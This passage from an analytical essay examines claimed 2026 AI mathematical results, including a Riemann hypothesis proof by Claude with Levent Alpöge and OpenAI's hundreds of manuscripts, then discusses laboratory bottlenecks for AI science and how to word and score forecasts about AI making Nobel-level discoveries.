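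In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes unexpected progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

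Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof on 20 November. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the real case that most resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

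The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the hypothesis that uses polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov limited how many points there could be by building a function with a repeated zero at each one. If the function can have at most 1,000 zeros in total, and each point counts as ten, there can be at most 100 points. With whole numbers, there is no obvious way to make a zero count more than once. Claude suggested replacing the repetitions with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, one for each repetition, and proposed that the chain's length should be the square root of the range of numbers. For primes up to a million, that means 1,000 lifts. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

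He published the proof not as an ordinary paper but as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks that found no errors in almost 1.5 million linked definitions and results. Rubinstein also confirmed a version posted on 25 November that runs to 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

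Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, and Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), people using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft within about eight hours of its release.

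### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems in 17 fields. Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. 机器之心 reports that each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode. At that rate, one session running continuously would need about 46 days to produce all 372.

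The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. A formal check catches that kind of mistake only if somebody has formalised the argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in November that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and that nobody had yet run the stricter checks on many of the results.

Lean code also doesn't verify the written paper that accompanies it, so a theorem can be right even if the explanation people read is wrong. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Torres, the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the solution's Lean proof does not match the written one.

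Outsiders disagree on the number of results. Torres gives 377 and Williams gives 706. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 files, the number left after the withdrawals, and failed to credit other people's ideas properly. Counting manuscripts instead of problems would almost double the model's apparent output.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier batch from August, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. The $200 excludes the cost of developing the model and the time people then spent using it to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

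### Measured against Kitano's demands

Kitano wanted a machine that would make important discoveries autonomously and continuously, and would eventually choose its own questions and explain its answers. The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet some of these demands more fully than anything the companies' laboratories have produced.

No Nobel Prize covers mathematics, so a proof in number theory cannot meet the literal goal of winning one. Proofs about the physical world sometimes can, as when Roger Penrose received half of the 2020 physics prize for showing mathematically that general relativity leads to black holes. If the goal is a discovery of equal importance, even without a prize, the Riemann proof has an excellent claim to meeting it, since the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A strict reader could still object that Kitano had medicine and chemistry in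 mind.

The proof's importance is also uncertain. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the answer itself told them little. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

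Alpöge's role makes Claude's autonomy harder to judge. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* concludes that the proof seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. The best test of a human contribution is to rerun the system without it, and the August attempt is a crude version of that test. Claude failed when it had only the problem, and a later effort with Alpöge's guidance succeeded. But the comparison probably overstates his share, because by November Claude also had OpenAI's October result to build on and may have been a stronger model. Alpöge may also have a reason to understate his share, since he works for the company that sells Claude, though a mathematician has a strong personal reason not to give away credit for the Riemann hypothesis.

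OpenAI's model had much less help. A single prompt leaves little room for a person to supply the decisive idea, and the fair standard for autonomy allows people to provide computers and money. OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May, but it told Quanta Magazine that one of these papers came from "everyone at OpenAI", which doesn't reveal who did what. A log of the prompts would be better evidence of what people contributed than the list of authors is.

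OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, may be the result that best combines importance with light human direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering". If a single prompt produced this proof, it is stronger evidence for autonomous discovery than the Riemann proof is.

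People posed all the main problems in both cases. Mathematicians had spent decades working out which problems mattered, so the machines did not have to do this, one of the hardest parts of research. Claude's August result is a small exception because nobody had asked it to improve that bound, but the bound was already a well-known target. A better test would be whether a machine can propose a conjecture that mathematicians find worth years of effort.

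The flow of results is the most impressive part. OpenAI solved one fairly famous problem in May, ten more in August, Navier–Stokes in September and hundreds in October, and posted three further results on 26 October. This is surely enough for a continuous flow if ordinary research results count. It is less certain that the flow can continue, because the model had already tried about 4,000 problems and the ones it failed on are presumably harder. People or machines will eventually have to supply new problems.

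The Riemann proof does worst on explanation. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of the outline in his announcement. Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide, but it still depends on 13 statements that it does not prove, and for those a reader has to rely on the Lean code. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they are. He puts the Riemann proof last and ranks first a proof about idealised fluids, which three mathematicians wrote for human readers with heavy help from AI.

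This matters to many mathematicians because they regard proofs as a means to understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that a proof is a weaker sign of understanding when a machine can produce it without any, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from. Huiberts considers explanation part of the minimum duty of anyone who proves a theorem. However, people can sometimes understand a machine's work within weeks, as human experts did with the quasi-Riemann proof.

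| Demand | Riemann proof | OpenAI's October manuscripts | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Met | Probably met by a few | Whether mathematics counts as science |
| Autonomy | Partly met | Largely met | How much guidance and selection people may provide |
| Choice of question | Not met | Not met | Little, because people posed the problems |
| Continuous flow | One result | Met | Whether the machine must also find new problems |
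| Explanation | Not yet met | Met for some results | Whether the machine has to do the explaining itself |

### Cheap checks and slow experiments

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, cheaply and almost without error. Suppose a system can check one candidate a second, or 86,400 a day, while a laboratory tests candidates in weekly batches of 100, or 5,200 a year. If one candidate in 100,000 is a success, the system should find one in a little over a day, and the laboratory in about 19 years. Matching the system's speed would take 6,048 such laboratories, and with weekly batches there would still be only 52 chances a year to learn from the results.

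Researchers also learn less from a failed experiment than from a failed proof. Lean reports which step went wrong when it rejects an argument, but when a powder fails to form the intended material, the material may be impossible to make or the recipe may be bad. If one recipe in five works for a material that can be made, the first three recipes will all fail 51% of the time, so three failures are little reason to give up.

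Success can be just as ambiguous. The Lean community needed about a day to certify 17 million lines, while the A-Lab team took more than two years to correct a paper about 41 powders. Not all mathematics is so easy to check; an expert spent months on Masullo's draft. The advantage comes from formal proof, which has no equivalent in laboratory science.

This explains why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, reacted so strongly to the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes his prediction that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He may be right, but most laboratory tests give much less definite results than a proof checker does.

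### The case for laboratories next

Periodic's co-founder Liam Fedus made the case for laboratories in an October 2026 podcast interview reported by 机器之心. He believes AI became good at programming once models could work on a problem for a long time and get reliable signals of success. Programmers had also published a huge amount of code, much of it with tests that show whether it works. Most sciences have nothing similar. AlphaFold could predict protein structures because biologists had spent decades measuring them.

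Fedus thinks published data on materials are much worse, because they are noisy and leave out most failures. Even a superintelligent system that had read everything and run every simulation, he argues, might still have several explanations that fit what is known, and somebody would have to do an experiment to find out which is true.

That is a convincing argument that AI scientists need experiments, and materials are a reasonable place to start because tests are fairly quick and good simulators exist for many of them. But it is not evidence that a laboratory will do for materials what Lean did for mathematics. Fedus, whose company Periodic has spent heavily on laboratories, also said that soon after it set up a small one, its scientists had more data than they could understand. More robots would make this problem worse. AI may help the scientists interpret the data, as Periodic intends, but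 its interpretations would need checking too.

Biology is harder still. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), the computer scientist Marinka Zitnik and four colleagues accept that AI scientists have produced several findings that laboratories confirmed, but call the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". To close it, an AI would have to reason about a problem for days or months and test its ideas by computer, in laboratories and in clinics. It would also have to learn from results that are sparse, late and noisy.

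Late results are hard to learn from. Suppose a system makes 30 decisions in designing a drug and finds out three months later that the drug failed in mice. One or more bad decisions may have been responsible, or the mice may have been unusual. At four results a year, it could take a long time to find out which. A system working on a 30-step proof can test each step separately.

Under Zitnik's solution, scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI would keep reviewing its hypotheses and record which one led to each result. Such a system could be extremely useful, and its records would make an audit much easier, but even if it worked perfectly, it would not make discovery fully autonomous.

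Some biological tests are already cheap enough for a loop of design and testing to work. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target. After several rounds, tests against other targets showed that many of the strands stuck to almost anything. The agents worked out the cause from raw sequencing data and switched to strands with different structures, which restored the preference for the right target. A successful AI scientist would often have to recognise, as these agents did, that a promising result is misleading and change course. But DNA is unusually easy to make and read, so the same loop would be slower and more expensive for most biological molecules.

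### The strongest doubts

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, gives reason for caution. It found only nine systems that genuinely closed the loop, and in seven of them a program or other mechanical test judged the results. Only one, a materials system from 2020 called CAMEO, had outside confirmation from physical experiments, and it uses no language model. The standard is high, and newer laboratory systems may come to meet it, but the survey's count fits the view that language models have done best where a computer can check the answer.

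When no such test exists, many systems use one language model to judge another. The survey warns that a made-up result needs to get past the judge only once to enter the system's store of knowledge, where later work will treat it as fact. If the judge catches 99% of false results, about ten of every 1,000 will get through. Lean would reject them in mathematics, but laboratory researchers may find them only by repeating the experiments that built on them.

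Williams suggests that the ability that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model could settle the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* argues that better reasoning also helps outside mathematics, but it describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. If it is right on both points, stronger models will mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

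Choosing the question may be the bigger obstacle. The proofs of 2026 are very strong evidence that machines can solve important problems, but almost no evidence about whether machines can find them. Mathematicians could give OpenAI's model thousands of precisely stated problems, each with an answer that a computer could in principle check. A biologist who wants to understand Alzheimer's disease has no such list, and much of the work is finding a question that an experiment can answer.

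## Turning a promise into a question with an answer

Some people predicted something like the proofs of 2026 and others thought nothing of the kind was near, but it is hard to say exactly who was right. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within "a year or year and a half". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. Hassabis apparently meant Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, announced a solution to it in September 2026, about two months after his time ran out. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. He gave no date, so nobody can mark him wrong, though 15 months seems short for "very far away". *Wave 2* (2025), a survey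 of expert forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes both remarks.

### Who predicted what

In a Scientific American article of October 2025, Ross King called it "almost certain" that AI would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, but whether that takes 10 years or 50 matters a great deal to anyone planning around it. In the same article, Sam Rodriques expected the breakthrough in materials or in treating diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's.

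OpenAI has given four dates. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two in a livestream that month, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information attributes the same forecast to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The other two dates come from OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025. The forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was far too modest, since OpenAI's model solved or advanced hundreds of mathematical problems that year.

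Two more predictions come from *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), for which Grove interviewed Nobel laureates in July. The table compares the main predictions.

| Who | When | What they predicted | Falls due | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Runs Anthropic |
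| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | A Millennium problem solved in "a year or year and a half" | Mid-2026 | Runs Google DeepMind |
| Daniel Litt | March 2025 | AI will not match the best few mathematics papers of 2025 | 2030 | Has a bet on it |
| Ross King | October 2025 | AI good enough for a Nobel, in "50 years or 10" | 2035 or 2075 | Builds robot scientists and helps organise the Nobel Turing Challenge |
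| Sam Rodriques | October 2025 | A Nobel-worthy discovery by AI "by 2030 at the latest" | 2030 | Runs FutureHouse |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Runs OpenAI |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Runs OpenAI |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Sells AI models |
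| OpenAI | November 2025 | Systems that can make "more significant discoveries" | "2028 and beyond" | Sells AI models |
| Michael Levitt | July 2026 | "All experiments will be done automatically" | Mid-2036 | Uses AI in his work |
| Omar Yaghi | July 2026 | AI will not matter more than people in Nobel-winning research | His lifetime | Leads an AI-assisted materials institute |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | October 2025 | Talk of Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists is hype | None | Academic AI researcher |
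| Yolanda Gil | October 2025 | Such discoveries are distant if language models keep the spotlight | None | Works on the methods she wants funded |

Most sceptics, unlike most believers, don't name a date. Kambhampati argues that AI knows the world only through data and will therefore struggle to ask fresh questions. He may be right, but he doesn't say for how long. Stefan Hell, another laureate whom Grove interviewed, said that AI "won't find a cure for cancer". A prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not confirmed, because it could still happen later.

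Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is the exception. He offered the entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu 3 to 1 odds that AI would not, by 2030, autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost similar to that of human experts. Those odds make sense only for someone who is at least 75% sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that in February 2026, nine months before the Riemann proof, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. His change of mind was clear because he had said in advance what would count against him.

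### What the forecasting platforms ask

On Metaculus, people enter probabilities or dates and the site combines them. On Manifold, they trade with play money, and the price of a "yes" serves as the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

Forecasts vary widely with small differences in a question's wording. In November 2025 forecasters gave 38% to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and its median date is December 2035. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* forbids people to add any mathematical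 insight. The vaguest question on Manifold, *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, has the highest probability. It requires "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field", and traders soon argued about whether AlphaFold counted.

Another question, Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022), is about the Nobel itself. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) covers the bet with Litt, and Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* covers research on AI. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, estimates when the startup Discovery Loop will make its first discovery in natural science or engineering.

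| Question | Forecast | Made in | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Clay accepts the proof, and five mathematicians judge AI's part |
| Manifold: AI solves one before 2030 | 31% | 2025 | A journal paper or Clay's acceptance |
| Manifold: "Nobel Prize worth work" by 2030 | 86% | 2025 | No rule beyond the phrase |
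| Metaculus: an AI wins a Nobel | June 2039 | 2025 | An award |
| Besiroglu: papers fit for a top journal by March 2030 | 63% | April 2026 | Litt's judgement |
| Manifold: AI research mostly autonomous | 11% by June 2027 | 2026 | Three judges review 20 leading papers |
| FutureSearch: Discovery Loop's first discovery outside computing | February 2030 | November 2026 | Peer review or independent validation |

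Most of these forecasts predate the proofs of autumn 2026, and some now look badly out of date. In late 2025, for example, the median Metaculus date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. The Nobel forecast is also unstable. An earlier Metaculus median was December 2045, more than six years later than the one in the table, and the newer forecast gives a 25% chance of a date after 2081.

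### The seven parts of a question

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked how likely an AI-created hit song was, replied that the answer ranged "from like 80% to 5%" depending on the criteria. For a discovery, the criteria have seven parts: which system counts, what it must do, how much human help is allowed, how important the discovery must be, the deadline, who judges, and how disputes are settled.

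FutureSearch counts only one company's system, which is right for judging that company. A question about the whole field should count any AI system, which requires a definition of AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about sales of AI-discovered drugs, some forecasters wondered whether decades-old statistical methods would qualify. A loose definition includes successes from unexpected places, but it also makes a lucky result more likely because more systems count. If 200 systems each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

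The act should be something that has happened in public. OpenAI's forecast of AI "capable of" small discoveries doesn't meet this standard, because nobody could ever show that no system was capable of one. Besiroglu's question is much stricter. It requires AI to write number-theory papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, more than once, for at most $100,000 of computing each. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost at least $10 million, 100 times that limit, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Repeated success is better evidence of general ability, but Nobel-level discoveries are so rare that a second could take many years.

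Published questions differ most in how much human help they allow. The loosest standard came from David Pendlebury, who tracks likely laureates for the analytics company Clarivate. Shortly before the 2024 prizes, in AFP's *Will artificial intelligence one day win a Nobel Prize?*, he was sure that prizes "somehow assisted by computation" would come within a decade. AlphaFold's makers won one within weeks. At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* rules out any human assistance during the solution. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents without contributing expert knowledge, so that solution could pass Manifold's rule for 2030 but fail its rule for 2035. Responsible companies will keep people supervising their machines, so under a rule this strict the answer could stay "no" long after machines were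 doing all the scientific thinking.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, offers a sensible compromise. Its *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* allows people to set the broad field and provide physical access, but they "cannot quietly supply the central idea". A decision record would show whether they had supplied it.

The same review shows that a loose threshold of importance is hard to score. It had forecast that AI agents would make a "meaningful" discovery, from hypothesis to paper, by late 2026. Three systems reported discoveries, but scientists did not broadly agree on their significance, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the forecast "partial". Comparing a result with past Nobel-winning discoveries is stricter, but it takes many judges and some years. A measured target, such as a superconductor's temperature,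 is quick to check and hard to dispute, but it works only for discoveries that somebody has thought of in advance.

The deadline "by 2030" can mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030, and when Rodriques spoke, the later date gave AI almost a quarter more time. The question also has to separate the date of the discovery from the date of its confirmation. FutureSearch notes that papers on two AI research systems, FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, spent 12 to 14 months in review. If peer review has to finish by the end of 2028, a discovery made in 2028 will usually come too late. It is better to require the discovery by the deadline and allow two more years for checking.

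More judges are usually better. If each judge reaches the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Adding judges does not help if they share a bias. A lone judge is easier to arrange and can be fair. The student who wrote Manifold's question *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* promises not to bet on it. Litt has a stake in the question he will judge, but says he will lean towards his opponent if the outcome is unclear.

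Another method is to settle the question by a vote of the forecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. A vote avoids some arguments over definitions, but the forecast is then about the panel's opinion. Readers also have to check whether a percentage is the chance of a majority or the expected share of yes votes, since somebody who expects 30% of the panel to vote yes may think a majority almost impossible.

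The rule for disputes should state what happens if the evidence is missing or is later discredited. "No" is a good default if a developer won't show who supplied the idea. Careless rules can make a forecast meaningless. On Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, "No proof" stood at 86%, but the rules cancel the market if no proof appears. Anyone who correctly bet on "No proof" would only get their stake back, so the 86% is not a reliable probability.

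### Rodriques's sentence, rewritten three ways

Rodriques predicted that AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize "by 2030 at the latest". Loose, middle and strict versions of the prediction might look like this.

| Part | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Any software that learns from data | Any AI system or team of systems | One system, named before the project starts |
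| Act | Contributes a step that people could not have managed without it | Makes a discovery that outsiders confirm as true and new | The same, in physics, chemistry or medicine |
| Human help | Any | People may choose the problem, suggest approaches and do bench work, but the machine supplies the decisive idea and interprets the result | Money, equipment, repairs and a broad brief |
| Importance | Three of five experts call the result worthy of a Nobel | Judges prefer it to past prizewinning work in at least 25% of comparisons | The same |
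| Deadline | Announced by the end of 2030 | Announced between October 2025 and the end of 2030, and confirmed by the end of 2032 | Announced between October 2025 and the end of 2029, and confirmed by the end of 2031 |
| Judge | Five scientists whom a forecasting platform picks | A large panel with no stake in the result | The same, with an auditor who reads the decision record |
| Disputes | The platform decides | "No" if the record does not show who had the idea | The same, and a retraction by the end of 2035 turns a "yes" into a "no" |

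AlphaFold passes the loose version. People could not have predicted 200 million protein structures without it, and the Nobel committee recognized the work's importance with a prize in 2024. That was a year before Rodriques spoke, so the loose version had already been met when he made the promise. This is why the other two versions have a start date. AlphaFold would fail them even without one, because people had the decisive ideas.

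The Riemann proof also passes the loose version, if mathematics counts. It fails the strict one because people chose the problem and the field is wrong. The middle version is harder to apply. The judges could compare the proof with results that won the Abel Prize, and it would probably do well. They would then have to decide whether the decisive idea was Claude's long chain of theta lifts or the pair of ideas that Levent Alpöge was already combining. A full log of the work might settle this. Without one, the rule for disputes makes the answer "no", even if Claude deserves the credit.

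Suppose that in March 2029 a company announces that its robotic laboratory has found a material that superconducts at −20°C and ordinary pressure. The AI chose the elements, worked out the recipe and recognised what the measurements meant, while people only repaired the furnaces. Four other laboratories repeat the result within a year. The discovery easily passes the loose and middle versions. Whether it passes the strict one depends on the instructions. It fails if people told the machine to look for superconductors, because they chose the question. If they asked only for a way to waste less electricity, and the machine chose superconductors over better batteries or transformers, it passes.

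| Case | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes | No | No |
| Riemann proof | Yes | Depends on who had the decisive idea | No |
| Superconductor from a robotic laboratory | Yes | Yes | Only if the machine chose to look for one |

The middle version is the fairest to Rodriques if it leaves out mathematics, since he was talking about materials and disease. It would read: "Between October 2025 and the end of 2030, will anyone announce a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine that meets three conditions: an AI system supplied the decisive idea and the interpretation, other laboratories confirm the discovery by the end of 2032, and independent judges prefer it to past prizewinning work in at least 25% of comparisons?" He might reasonably object that he never promised the machine would do the interpreting. It would be best to ask him now whether he accepts this wording,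 while nobody knows which wording favours him.

One forecaster can give the three versions very different probabilities. The loose version is already certain. For the other two, suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will play a large part in a Nobel-level discovery in one of the three sciences by the deadline. If there is a 50% chance that the machine supplies the idea and interpretation in such a discovery, the middle version has a 15% chance. If there is then a 15% chance that the machine also chose the question, the strict version has about a 2% chance, or slightly less because its deadline is earlier.

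### How questions go wrong

Questions about a prize are easy to settle. Anybody could answer Manifold's *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* by checking the list of winners on the Nobel website. Metaculus' question of the same name resolved "yes". But both questions were about a prize for people, and a prize can come long after the work.

The Millennium problems show how much the wait can distort a forecast. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute will consider a solution only if it was published in a suitable outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians have generally accepted it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute called the Riemann proof historic in December 2026 but said that a computer check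 was not enough and that people had to understand it. If a journal publishes the proof in mid-2027, the institute can consider it in mid-2029 at the earliest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on Clay's acceptance, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", even though the proof appeared a year earlier. A forecaster who predicted the proof to the month and gave 95% would score very badly. The superforecaster Dan Mayland read the rules and gave 2%, as he explains in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median for the experts and for other superforecasters. The only Millennium prize so far came seven years after the solution, and the same delay would put a decision on Riemann in about 2034.

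OpenAI has said it will not seek the Navier–Stokes prize, though the Clay Institute does not accept direct submissions anyway. The decision could still matter because a company with no interest in the prize has less reason to prepare a journal paper, and without one the prize question may never resolve in its favour.

Another mistake is to let the people who made a promise decide whether they kept it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had its automated research intern on time. Fortune (2026) noted that this was by OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim may well be true on that definition. In March, however, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) had described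 the goal as a system that could tackle research problems independently from end to end. OpenAI's own data suggest that its agents fall short of that. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the promised researcher as an AI that handles entire projects autonomously, while OpenAI now describes one that works "under human supervision". S5 Labs may have overstated the goal, but the argument over how much autonomy was promised is likely to return in March 2028. An outside judge could agree on a test with the company now, for example 20 research goals of one sentence each, with a limit on how often people may step in.

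Definitions can also change while people are betting. Besiroglu opened his market in March 2025 and clarified the rules in March and May. Under the clarified rules, AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly, or autonomously make a single exceptional achievement, "such as proving the Riemann hypothesis". He published and dated the changes, but anyone who had bet before May had bet on a different question. He also didn't define "autonomously", so Litt could have to decide whether Alpöge's guidance disqualifies the Riemann proof.

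Partial credit gives a forecaster similar room. The State of AI Report graded 8 of its first 59 forecasts (14%) as partial, and then 5 of the 10 it made in 2025. Its review of its own accuracy (State of AI Report, 2026) advises readers to be suspicious of partial grades and gives a reason for each, so outsiders can regrade them. The report's overall hit rate is 48% without partial credit and 57% with it.

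### Questions for 2028, 2030 and 2035

People should be able to tell before 2050 whether the Nobel Turing Challenge is on course. Each question below would test one ability that a machine would need to meet it.

| By the end of | Question | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Will an AI system complete at least 20 of Ai2's 40 harder research projects? | Finishing whole projects |
| 2028 | Will an outside laboratory remake 20 materials that a robotic laboratory has announced as new, and find at least 16 of them new and correctly identified? | Producing reliable results |
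| 2028 | Will ten research groups with no link to the developer publish work on a question that an AI system proposed without a request for that topic? | Choosing questions |
| 2030 | Will an AI agent take raw data from a particle collider and a one-line goal, and produce an analysis that passes peer review? | Sustained work on messy data |
| 2030 | Will two outside laboratories confirm a superconductor that works above 150 kelvin at ordinary pressure, in a material that an AI system chose? | Discovery in the physical world |
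| 2035 | Will a regulator approve a drug for which an AI system chose both the target and the molecule? | Discovery in biology |
| 2035 | Will robots have done all the bench work in at least half of 200 biology papers picked at random? | Automation of laboratories |
| 2035 | Will a machine with only a broad brief make a discovery that passes the comparison with past Nobel winners? | The whole ambition |

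The collider question adapts Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously perform peer-review-quality LHC particle physics analysis*, which traders put at 55% for the end of 2029. Its rules currently say, presumably by mistake, that the market resolves "NO" if the agent succeeds, so the 55% may combine bets from traders who followed the title with bets from traders who followed the rules. The question about robots makes Levitt's prediction testable, because a single experiment done by hand would make his "all experiments" false.

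An intermediate question is most useful when believers and sceptics expect different answers. Suppose believers put the chance of a "yes" to the question about choosing topics at 70% and sceptics put it at 10%. A reader who starts out giving the believers a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 88% after a "yes" and lower it to 25% after a "no". The Ai2 projects are a weaker test because Qiushi Engine had already completed four of the 40 by September 2026, and both camps probably expect fast improvement. If believers put the chance of a "yes" at 95% and sceptics at 80%, a "yes" would raise the reader's estimate only from 50% to 54%, though a "no" would lower it to 20%.

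The drug question needs the most careful wording. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 5% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040, while superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. Many of them counted any drug that AI had helped to find. If the question requires the AI to choose both the target and the molecule, a "yes" is much less likely but would be much better evidence of autonomy. Trials take so long that any drug approved by 2035 will probably be in human testing by about 2029, so forecasters will have a good idea of the answer years before the deadline.

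## Scoring the forecasts before and after their dates

Once people agree on what would settle a question, they can grade anyone who has put a probability on it. The grade should depend on how confident the forecaster was, because giving 95% to an event that never happens is a worse mistake than giving it 60%.

### Two ways to score a probability

The simpler method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

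Brier score = (f − x)<sup>2</sup>

Here f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The other common method is the logarithmic score, which uses natural logarithms:

Logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happened, or −ln(1 − f) if it did not

Lower is better on both. The table shows the scores for an event that fails to happen.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
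|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
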